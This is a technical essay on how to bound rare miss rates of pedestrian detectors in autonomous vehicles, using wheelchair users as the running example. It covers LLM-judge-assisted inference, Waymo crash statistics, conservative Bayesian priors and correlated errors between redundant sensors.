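Machine-labelled encounters are another kind of borrowed evidence. A company could use a large offline model, which doesn't have to run in real time, as a judge that reviews recordings and flags encounters where the detector seems to have missed someone. The judge can check 100,000 encounters when people can check only a few thousand, but it makes mistakes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) warns that treating such labels as true gives invalid results.

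Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a smaller human-checked sample to correct the judge. The estimated miss rate is

(share of machine-checked encounters that the judge flags) + (average of human verdict minus judge's verdict in the human-checked sample)

where a verdict is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge flags 0.30% of 100,000 encounters. In a separate sample of 5,000, people find six misses and the judge flags 12 encounters. The correction is (6 − 12)/5,000, or −0.12%, so the estimate is 0.18%. The human-checked sample alone would give 0.12%. The estimate is higher because the judge flagged fewer encounters in that sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample was easier than average.

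Chen and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for how much human work this saves. With a large machine-checked set, the required number of human labels falls by about R², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For yes-or-no verdicts, they calculate it from the miss rate, the share of misses that the judge flags and the share of successful detections that it wrongly flags. If the judge flags 90% of misses, the formula gives these savings:

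| Successful detections wrongly flagged | Saving at a 30% miss rate | Saving at 1% | Saving at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 42% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 81% | 43% |
| 0.01% | 86% | 89% | 81% |

The same judge saves 83% of the work on a poor detector but only 7% on a good one, because when misses are rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than correct ones. The saving is then roughly the share of misses that the judge flags multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct.

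A judge cannot save more than about half the human labels if it is wrong at least as often as the detector misses someone. Suppose the detector misses 100 people and the judge flags 90 of them. The judge's first ten errors are the people it failed to flag, so if it makes at least 100 errors, at least 90 are false alarms, and at most half of its flags are correct. As detectors improve, companies need more accurate judges to save the same share of human labels.

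*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) covers using one language model to evaluate another. Its method includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can allow them to differ between kinds of cases. This is useful for rare slices, where a judge may be less accurate than elsewhere, but the error rates must be known precisely. If a judge flags 0.1% of encounters and its false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.1%, all its flags could be false alarms.

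### When the human-checked sample contains no misses

Suppose people check 300 encounters with wheelchair users and find no misses, and the judge flags no misses in those 300 or in 100,000 more. The estimated miss rate and the correction are then both zero, and the method's usual interval shrinks to zero width, as the Wald interval does.

But the detector and the judge may both fail to recognise the same 1% of wheelchair users, for instance those in reclining chairs. The judge would never flag these misses, however many recordings it processed. Only the 300 human checks could reveal them, so the 95% bound on the rate of misses that the judge overlooks is still about 1%, the same as without the judge.

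More careful statistics do not remove this limit. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) extends the method to e-values, numbers that measure the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 no more than 5% of the time. With e-values, engineers can improve the judge during the test without invalidating the result. For the hypothesis that the miss rate is at least 0.1%, n clean human checks give an e-value of 1/0.999^n, which reaches 20 after 2,995 checks, the same number that the exact binomial method requires.

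To gain more from the judge, engineers have to show that it detects misses. If it flags all of 29 known misses, they can claim with 95% confidence that it flags at least 90% of misses. If it then flags none of 100,000 encounters, they can claim, also with 95% confidence, that misses it would flag occur in at most 0.003% of encounters. Both claims hold together with at least 90% confidence, which bounds the rate of all misses at 0.003%/0.9, or about 0.0033%.

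That would be a 300-fold improvement on 1%, but it assumes that the 29 misses are a random sample of the detector's misses on wheelchair users. Engineers who have seen no such misses must take them from older detectors or other slices. People probably noticed those misses because the person was easy to see, which would also make the misses easy for the judge to catch. The 100,000 encounters must also include wheelchair users whom the judge does not recognise, so the judge cannot be used to select the encounters.

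### Synthetic test data

Engineers can also generate images of wheelchair users instead of collecting real ones. If the detector misses nobody in 10,000 independently generated encounters, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.03%, but only for encounters like those the generator produces. If 2% of real wheelchair users have a type of chair that never appears in the generated images, the detector could miss all of them and the test would not show it.

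Some sampling methods can reduce the number of synthetic cases needed. Subset simulation splits a rare failure into less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six steps with a 10% probability each give a combined probability of one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs per step, the relative error is about 23%. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match that. Engineers normally have to define the steps by hand, which requires knowing how the system fails. *SCARCE* (2026) instead learns them from data, for failures such as a language model violating its safety rules.

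These methods make it easier to measure the failure rate of the simulated system, but as with simulated driving, the real rate may differ. Even if the detector never misses a synthetic wheelchair user and detects all 300 real ones in a test, its miss rate on real wheelchair users could still be 1%.

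## Road mileage and evidence from earlier versions

A company whose vehicles already drive on public roads can also use their driving record as evidence. The vehicles encounter real people in natural proportions, and American rules require the company to report every crash with an injury. But crashes are a poor measure of misses, and the vehicles may have driven much of the mileage on software that the company has since replaced.

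### The RAND calculation

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that would take 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure for 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing test fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

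A death during testing, or a stricter claim, makes the required distance much longer. RAND's method takes about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019). Vehicles with this lower rate would kill about 43 people over that distance. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. RAND put them at 78 per 100 million miles in 2015, so 3.8 million miles without one would be enough to show that the vehicles match human drivers.

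By Waymo's count, its driverless taxis had driven more than 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, about the distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. That does not complete RAND's test, which allows no deaths and assumes that the vehicle stays the same. Waymo's tables group deaths with serious injuries. The company advises against comparing its record with the national average because crash rates vary by location.

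### Crashes by type

Waymo instead estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The next table covers the 220.6 million miles driven up to March 2026, for which Waymo reports crash counts by type, regardless of fault. The 95% intervals are calculated from the rounded counts using the exact Poisson method, the counterpart of Clopper-Pearson for events per mile. They do not include uncertainty in the human estimates.

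| Crashes with an injury | Human drivers | Waymo | Waymo's rate per 100 million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 863 | 156 | 71 (60 to 83) | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Cyclists | 56 | 9 | 4.1 (1.9 to 7.7) | 84% (69 to 93%) |
| Pedestrians | 81 | 6 | 2.7 (1.0 to 5.9) | 93% (84 to 97%) |
| Motorcyclists | 38 | 6 | 2.7 (1.0 to 5.9) | 84% (66 to 94%) |
| Serious or fatal, all types | 50 | 3 | 1.4 (0.3 to 4.0) | 94% (82 to 99%) |

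The upper end of the rate interval is 1.4 times the lower end for all injury crashes, about four times for cyclists, six times for pedestrians and 14 times for serious crashes. The reductions are still too large to be luck. They also do not depend on Waymo's correction for the injury crashes that human drivers never report, which it estimates at 32% of the total. Without the correction, the estimate for human drivers would fall from 81 pedestrian crashes to about 55, and the reduction would still be 89%.

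Individual cities have less data. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none there. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about eight over the same mileage, so the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 39% of the human rate. In Austin they would have had between two and three, and the bound is about 10% above the human rate. In Atlanta they would have had about one, and the bound is 2.4 times the human rate.

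Waymo's table has no row for wheelchair users. If 1% of the pedestrians injured by human drivers use wheelchairs, human drivers would have had 0.8 crashes injuring a wheelchair user in 220.6 million miles. Even if Waymo had none, the upper bound on its rate would be 3.7 times the human rate. Waymo would need about 820 million miles without such a crash to bring that bound down to the human rate.

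Independent research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers on average. The study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Yet Waymo's crash rate in Austin, one of the four cities in the study, was higher than that of human drivers, as Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) points out. The overall reduction of 68% does not show this difference. The claim is also limited because the vehicles drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes.

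### Misses that cause no crash

Most misses probably end without a crash, because the person is not in the vehicle's path, another sensor reacts, or the person gets out of the way. Suppose a fleet has met 10,000 wheelchair users and hit none of them. By the rule of three, the chance of a crash per encounter is at most 0.03%. That chance is at least the miss rate multiplied by h, the probability that a miss leads to a crash, so the bound on the miss rate is 0.03% / h:

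| Chance that a miss causes a crash | Bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 30% |

A vehicle could have a clean crash record even if its detector misses almost a third of wheelchair users, as long as the people it misses are nearly always unharmed. The record is therefore better evidence of the vehicle's safety than of the detector's quality.

Crashes can also happen without a miss. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a July 2026 report from Miami Beach, in which a car making a U-turn struck a cyclist and threw the bicycle against a Waymo vehicle that had already stopped. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries, and Waymo had to report the crash. Counting such crashes as misses would overstate the miss rate, but excluding them requires someone to judge the cause of every crash.

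To measure misses directly, the company has to find the encounters in its recordings and check whether the detector registered each person. At an average of 15 miles per hour, 270 million miles take 18 million hours. At the illustrative rate of one wheelchair user every 10,000 hours, the fleet would have encountered 1,800. If reviewers confirmed that the detector missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.17%, still above a target of 0.1%. Even that bound would be valid only if the detector had stayed the same throughout.

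### The older argument about very low failure rates

Aviation engineers met this problem before carmakers did. As Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) recall in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, civil aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none should occur in the life of an aircraft type. Engineers translate this as at most one such failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

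In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that nobody could demonstrate such low failure rates before an aircraft enters service. A system can be far worse than required and still pass any test its makers can practically run. Engineers also could not generally prove the software free of faults, which would have avoided the problem.

Western aviation authorities accept evidence of good development practice rather than asking for a statistical demonstration that software meets the target. The British nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good practice and independent checks, including statistical tests, but usually for systems with less extreme targets. Littlewood and Strigini recommended using Bayesian inference to combine test results with earlier knowledge, which requires the assessor to choose a prior distribution. When a test has no failures, the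 shape of the prior can decide the result, as with the contrast agent and the newborn screening test.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that evidence can support, and the calculation uses the worst prior distribution consistent with them. In the simplest case, the assessor believes with probability t that the miss rate is at most g, a goal stricter than the target p.

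Suppose the detector then completes n encounters without a miss. A miss rate of x gives this result with probability (1 − x)^n, so Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each rate by that factor. The assessor wants to know how much of the resulting total belongs to rates at or below p. The worst prior makes this share as small as possible:

- It places the probability t exactly at g, because a clean test favours lower rates and g is the highest rate that the belief allows.
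- It places nothing between g and p, because those rates would also meet the target.
- It places the remaining 1 − t just above p, where a detector fails to meet the target but has the best chance of passing the test.

The probability that the detector meets its target is then at least

t(1 − g)^n / (t(1 − g)^n + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n)

For this to reach 95%, the first term in the denominator must be 19 times the second. Solving for n gives

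n = ln(19(1 − t) / t) / ln((1 − g) / (1 − p))

With a target of 0.1% and a goal one tenth as high, 0.01%, the formula gives:

| Prior belief that the goal is met | Clean encounters for 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical test takes 2,995 encounters whatever the assessor believes. The Bayesian calculation requires fewer only if t is above about 56%.

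A few hundred encounters add little confidence in either case. After 300 encounters with wheelchair users and no misses, an assessor who began 90% confident is 92% confident, and one who began at 50% is at 57%.

Shortening the test from 2,995 encounters to 830 also makes it easier for an inadequate detector to pass. A detector with a miss rate just above 0.1% has a 44% chance of completing 830 encounters without a miss, compared with 5% for the classical test of 2,995. The shorter test is adequate only if such detectors are as uncommon as the assessor believes. No number of encounters without a miss can support a bound below the goal g, because the stated belief does not distinguish between rates below g.

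For road deaths, Zhao, Robu and colleagues set the target at the human rate and the goal at one hundredth of it. If the prior probability that the vehicle meets the goal is 90%, it must drive 69 million miles without a death to reach a 95% probability of being at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million miles. If the prior probability is 10%, it must drive 476 million miles without a death.

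*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the shape of a smooth prior can implicitly add to the test evidence. Littlewood and Wright's reactor stopping rule, which uses a uniform prior, requires 4,602 failure-free demands for a 99% probability of handling the next 46 without failure. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: up to one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior with these probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands, about 42,000 more.

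The worst prior depends on the question, so a prior that is conservative for one question may be optimistic for another. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* against reusing the worst prior for a bound on the failure rate to calculate, for example, the expected failure rate.

### After a miss

If the detector misses one person, the simplest version of the method can no longer give any confidence, however many successes follow. The assessor's belief allows a miss rate of exactly zero, and the worst prior places the probability t on that rate, which a single miss then rules out.

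To avoid this, the assessor also has to state a lower limit on the miss rate. With t at 90% and a lower limit of one in a million, a test with one miss takes 7,660 encounters, compared with 830 for a test with no misses. The classical test with one allowed miss takes 4,742. Reducing the lower limit to one in a billion raises the requirement for the test with one miss from 7,660 to 14,557. The requirement rises because a miss is less likely from a nearly perfect detector, and so is stronger evidence against the belief that the detector is nearly perfect.

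Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that the type of failure also matters. They consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Some logs record only that the monitor failed, and a conservative method applied to the total number of failures does not allow for the missing detail. In one of their examples, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and has a lower limit for each type, needs about ten trillion further successes to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who has only the total would calculate that roughly a thousandth as many are enough.

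If the assessor knows the type but has a lower limit only for the two rates combined, no number of successes is enough. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with incomplete logs calculate the confidence for every possible split between the types and use the lowest. A company that wants to use its road record for a slice should therefore log misses and false alarms separately.

### What could justify the prior belief

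Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest starting with the share of systems that later proved free of safety faults, among similar systems that passed similar checks. Simulation can add confidence, as can a separate safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle, if that subsystem is simple enough for conventional verification. Salako and Muhammad add structured interviews with experts and recommend repeating the calculation with every defensible value of the starting probability t. After 830 clean encounters, the probability that the detector meets its target is 95% for an assessor who started at 90%, but 83% for one who started at 70%.

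A track record is hard to establish for a neural network on a rare slice. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of comparable slices meet the goal of a 0.01% miss rate, engineers would need 29 such slices, chosen at random, all of which meet it. Confirming that a single slice meets the goal takes 29,956 encounters without a miss, so all 29 would take almost 870,000. This would shorten the test on wheelchair users by 2,165 encounters. Another weakness of priors learnt from other slices is that wheelchair users may not resemble those slices.

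A simple safety subsystem is more promising, because a lidar system that brakes for any solid obstacle does not need to recognise a wheelchair. Bishop and colleagues think there could be strong prior confidence in such monitors in a mine or a factory. They do not expect this on public roads, where dangerous situations are more complicated and a vehicle that braked for every possible hazard would make too little progress to be useful. This confidence would also be about the vehicle's ability to stop, so it would not support a claim about the detector's miss rate.

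Evidence from any source can count only once. If the assessor chose 90% instead of 85% because of 300 clean encounters, those encounters cannot also count in the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels now wanted of automated vehicles. Conservative Bayesian inference answers part of the argument from 1993 by removing the need to invent a complete prior distribution, but showing a very low failure rate still requires strong evidence from outside the test.

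### Confidence for a limited period

Bishop and colleagues ask how far a fleet can drive before the chance of a first mishap exceeds an agreed limit, which is a more modest goal than bounding the failure rate permanently. If the fleet drives that far without a mishap, the longer record justifies a further stage of driving.

They start with a prior probability that the system has no relevant faults at all, and again use the worst prior for everything else. The answer depends only on the ratio between future and past operation. For a 95% chance of no mishap:

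| Prior probability of no faults | Future operation, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

The last row agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's argument. To be 95% sure that the system will operate a hundred times as long as before, the assessor has to be almost 95% sure at the outset.

In one example, the limit is a 10% chance of a mishap, and the assessor's prior confidence of 80% allows up to three times as much further operation as the fleet has already completed. One test car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. These 13 vehicle-months without a mishap justify another 39, which last 4.3 months if the fleet stays at nine cars. A growing fleet uses up the permitted operation sooner. If the multiple is five and the fleet adds the same number of vehicles every month, one year of safe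 operation supports about another year and a half rather than five.

It is implausible that a neural network has no faults at all, so Bishop and colleagues allow a very low failure rate instead of zero, as long as it adds negligible risk over the planned period. Their method suits early operation, when even one mishap would be alarming. Later, a large fleet will have some mishaps even if it is acceptably safe, and the published version of the method cannot handle them.

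For a rare slice, the same reasoning would apply to the next few hundred people. If the assessor starts out 82% sure that the detector never misses a wheelchair user, and the detector then finds all of the first 300, there is at least a 95% chance that it will find the next 300. With a uniform prior on the miss rate, that chance is 50%.

### When the software changes

Each of these calculations depends on what happens to the failure rate when the company installs new software:

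| Work | Assumption about a change |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | The overall crash rate stays constant, for instance because a separate safety subsystem dominates it |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2020 | The new version is no worse than the old one, with a stated probability |
| Bishop and colleagues, 2022 | Nothing changes, or the company has shown convincingly that changes do not reduce safety |
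| Salako and Muhammad, 2025 | The failure probability is the same before and after, even if a failure led to a repair |
| Salako and Muhammad, 2026 | The data come from the period between two significant updates |

A steady record of improvement is not enough to justify these assumptions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted several forecasting models to 51 months of Waymo data, in which human drivers took over from the software 528 times. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next takeover was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety decisions. If the latest update had made the software far worse, the forecast would not reflect it until the next failure.

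The 2020 paper is the only one of the five that quantifies doubt about an update. The assessor states a prior belief about the old version, as before, and a probability that the new version is no worse. The worst joint prior assigns the remaining probability to a case in which the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. In that case, the old version's successes provide no evidence about the new version.

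For the wheelchair example, suppose the old detector has found 830 people without a miss and the assessor started with 90% belief in the goal. The new version then needs:

| Doubt that the new version is at least as good | Further clean encounters |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 242 |
| 10% | 1,455 |
| 20% | 2,190 |

With a doubt of 10%, the new version needs more encounters than the old one did, even though the assessor now has more evidence. This is because the assessor had a direct reason to believe that the old version met the goal, but can trust the new one only by comparing it with the old. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect for road deaths. After 69 million miles without a death, a doubt of 1% requires 19 million more miles with the new version, and a doubt of 20% requires 170 million.

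A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. With a doubt of 1%, the new detector needs no clean encounters of its own after the old one has had about 1,200, but it needs about 500 again after the old one has had 20,000. Even a detector that met the goal would probably have missed someone by then, so the old version looks almost perfect, and its record gives the least evidence about the new one when that happens.

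The stated probability also has to apply to the slice. Feng and colleagues warn that retraining can improve a detector overall while making it worse for a small group. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is better on average may therefore have good reason to be less sure that it is better at detecting wheelchair users.

If a company updates its detector every month, with a 1% doubt about each update, the total doubt can reach 12% within a year. At the rate assumed earlier, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would together encounter about one wheelchair user a day. Collecting 830 encounters would take more than two years, and each monthly version would contribute about 30.

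## Redundant detectors and extrapolation from detector scores

A company that cannot find more wheelchair users may try to learn more from the 300 it has. It can install a second detector and multiply the two miss rates. It can also use the detector's confidence scores for the people it found to extrapolate how often it would miss someone. Either method can produce a very low estimated miss rate from a small sample, but each relies on an assumption that is hard to test with that sample.

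### The cost of direct evidence

Three mathematicians at the University of Wuppertal, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated how many labelled camera frames it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. They multiplied the following factors:

| Factor | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | Basis |
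|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres per road death | 250 million | 2.5 billion | German statistics for 2019, with an assumed tenfold margin in the upper estimate |
| Metres between labelled frames | 10 | 1 | Assumption |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3.0 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) | Zero-failure formula |
| Required improvement on human drivers | 10 times | 100 times | Assumption |
| Perception's share of the tolerable risk | 1/2 | 1/10 | Assumption |
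| **Labelled frames** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** | |
| Labelling cost per frame | €0.78 | €22.50 | 5 to 90 minutes of work, partly assumed |
| **Total labelling cost** | **€1.2 trillion** | **€518,000 trillion** | |

The paper's text gives the upper cost as €51,800 trillion, but the correct figure, shown in its table, is ten times higher. Even the lower cost is a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

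The upper frame count is about 15,000 times the lower one. The choice of confidence level accounts for a factor of three, and the researchers' assumptions for the remaining 5,000. The researchers call their assumptions ad hoc and ask for more research and public debate on several of them. Counting injuries instead of deaths would cut the frame counts by a factor of about a hundred.

They considered leaving out frames without road users but kept them, because some fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems began in situations a human would have thought harmless. They also assume that every perception failure is fatal. If only one failure in 1,000 killed someone, a thousandth as many frames would be enough.

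### What independence would save

Suppose two networks monitor the road, either one can raise the alarm, and their failures are independent. If each fails with probability p, both fail with probability p², so the engineers only have to show that each network's failure rate is below the square root of the target.

In the lower estimate, the target is one failure in 5 billion kilometres. Each network may then fail once in about 71,000 km. Showing this takes about 261,000 km of labelled driving per network, at 97.5% confidence for each so that both claims hold together with 95% confidence. With one frame every ten metres, the two tests need 52 million frames instead of 1.5 trillion. Three independent networks would need only about 2.1 million. (The paper gives 1.5 million because it omits the stricter confidence level that each of the three networks needs.)

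The saving depends on what counts as a trial. Gottschalk and colleagues treat each kilometre as a trial. If failures were independent from one frame to the next, the same formula would give about 5 million frames for two networks.

Redundancy looks just as attractive for a rare slice. If the target miss rate for wheelchair users is 0.1%, two independent detectors can meet it together when each misses at most 3.2%. 115 encounters without a miss are enough to show this for each detector, compared with 2,995 for a single detector that must meet the target alone.

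### When misses coincide

To see what happens without independence, let ρ be the correlation between the two detectors' misses. By definition, it is the covariance of the misses divided by their variance, and the variance is p(1 − p) if both detectors have miss rate p. The covariance is the probability that both miss, minus p². Rearranging gives

probability that both miss = ρ × p(1 − p) + p² ≈ ρp + p²

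When p is much smaller than ρ, the p² term hardly matters, and the pair's miss rate is about ρ times that of one detector. With a correlation of 0.01, each detector's miss rate can be at most 100 times the target, however strict the target is. This limits the saving to a factor of 100, before allowing for the need to test two networks. For the lower German estimate, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate 37 billion frames instead of 52 million.

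With the milder target of 0.1%, a correlation of 0.01 does little harm, but larger ones quickly use up the saving:

| Correlation | Highest miss rate allowed for each detector | Clean encounters for each detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 115 |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 135 |
| 0.1 | 0.92% | 398 |
| 0.4 | 0.25% | 1,480 |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 2,582 |
| 1 | 0.10% | 3,688 |

The engineers could also test the pair as a single system, which requires 2,995 encounters without a joint miss but no assumption about correlation. At a correlation of 0.7, testing the detectors separately would require only slightly fewer encounters.

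### Experiments with pairs of networks

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation on two standard collections of small images, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles). They trained pairs of simple networks and varied the training images, the architecture and the method for setting the initial weights.

| Training images | Correlation on EMNIST | Correlation on CIFAR10 |
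|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Different for each network | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Separate training images helped somewhat, but the networks also became less accurate.

The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. On the eighth of images with the least uncertainty, it was between 0.99 and 1, so when one network made a confident mistake, the other almost always erred too. On the most uncertain eighth, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.45. Uncertainty would therefore give a vehicle little warning of errors that both networks make.

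The researchers then tried to train the networks to be independent by adding a penalty whenever one network favoured the other's wrong answer. A heavy penalty on EMNIST pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked best, lowering the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%.

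Five networks trained separately on EMNIST all misclassified the same images, about 4% of the total. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only a few images in a million.

The networks' errors were less correlated when each network saw the object from a different angle. In a test with five networks and three-dimensional digits, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. All five were still wrong at once on about 3% of digits, compared with roughly 0.1% if their errors had been independent. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that, with correlations like these, redundancy reduces the test data needed by a factor of ten at most. They warn that their results do not directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

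### Cameras, lidar and radar

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide such a comparison for cameras and lidar. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes and recorded which of the two found each object. The last two columns follow from their results:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Correlation |
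|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Distance explains part of the overall correlation, because faraway objects are harder for both sensors to detect. But even within ten metres, the detectors jointly missed almost twice as many objects as they would if their misses were independent. For pedestrians at all distances, the correlation was 0.31.

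These are misses in single frames by detectors that miss many objects, so the correlation could be quite different for detectors that miss one encounter in 1,000. The labels may also make the correlation look too low, because nuScenes excludes boxes without any lidar or radar points, and a camera may well have missed some of those objects too.

Radar works in glare that blinds a camera, but it often fails to detect people. *TransCAR* (2023), a paper on combining the two sensors, reports that radar missed 78% of pedestrians and 36% of cars in the nuScenes training data. Car radar is usually mounted low, has a small vertical field of view and detects small objects poorly. Even if radar's misses were independent of the camera's, the two sensors together would miss only 22% fewer pedestrians than the camera alone.

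Using several detectors on one camera image is cheaper than adding sensors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tried this in a driving simulator. Their baseline detector erred on 19.4% of objects, counting false alarms as well as misses. With two detectors, both erred on 9.6% of objects, and with five, all erred on 4.4%. Five independent detectors with the baseline's error rate would all err on only 0.03%. The share of common errors depended on which detectors were combined. Two closely related YOLO models both erred on 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for two detectors with different designs.

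Some faults affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of software that freezes or delays frames before the vehicle combines its sensor data. It also warns that outside disturbances can interact with wear inside a sensor to produce errors that look like ordinary clutter.

To justify assuming independence, Werling and colleagues use different kinds of sensors and train each channel on separate data. The experiments above suggest that both measures help but do not remove the correlation. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that models of dependent failures exist, but note that their parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures. Berk (2018) also lists dependence between sensor technologies as a problem that researchers have not fully solved.

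### Why proving low correlation takes as much data

Engineers could try to measure the correlation and show that it is low enough. The correlation between rare misses is roughly the share of cases missed by detector A that detector B also misses, so only the cases A misses provide evidence about it.

Suppose detectors A and B each miss 3.2% of wheelchair users, and the target is for both to miss the same person at most 0.1% of the time. B must miss at most about 3.2% of the people A misses. By the rule of three, showing this requires B to detect all of about 95 people whom A missed. A misses only one person in 32, so finding 95 takes about 3,000 encounters, the same number needed to test the pair directly.

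Better detectors do not change this result. If A misses a share p of people and B may miss a share q of those, the engineers need 3/q misses by A, and each takes 1/p encounters to find. The total is 3/(pq) encounters, where pq is the joint target. Gottschalk and colleagues use a standard approximation for correlation coefficients and get nearly the same figure, 2.7 divided by the target.

The engineers cannot save work by searching their recordings for people whom only B reported. This search would find many of A's misses, but it would never find a person whom both A and B missed.

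### Redundancy on a rare slice

If a camera detector and a lidar detector each find all 300 wheelchair users, each has a miss rate of at most 1.2% at 97.5% confidence. Engineers who assume that the detectors' misses are independent can multiply the two bounds and claim a joint miss rate of at most 0.015%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.4, the bound is 0.5%. Without any assumption about correlation, 300 encounters without a joint miss give a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, the same as for a single detector.

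The test gives no estimate of the correlation, because neither detector missed anyone. Even if the camera had missed three people and the lidar had found all three, the lidar could still miss up to 63% of the people the camera misses, at 95% confidence.

The correlation between the two detectors' errors on pedestrians or cars, where engineers have more data, may not hold for wheelchair users. Both detectors were probably trained on few examples of wheelchairs, so they may fail on the same ones. If 1% of wheelchair users have a type of chair that neither detector has learned to recognise, the pair will miss about 1% of the slice, even if their other errors are independent. Cao and colleagues found too few objects in rare classes to derive rules for those classes.

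*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* describes a police officer whom the lidar detector labelled as an ordinary adult and the camera detector as a construction worker. Both still detected a person, which may be all the vehicle needs. Pairing the camera with a lidar system that brakes for any solid obstacle would be more promising than adding a second trained detector, but both can still miss the same person, for instance when a parked van blocks their view.

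### Reading a miss rate off the scores

A count treats a person the detector barely found the same as one it found easily. But detectors usually give each object a score and report the object only if its score is above a threshold. If all 300 wheelchair users scored far above the threshold, a miss seems less likely than if many scored close to it.

Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, use this information for software that sorts cases into two classes. They set the threshold at zero and assume that the scores in a class follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. If the scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a score below zero is

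Φ(−μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a mean five standard deviations above the threshold, this gives one miss in 3.5 million, even if the engineers have only 300 scores.

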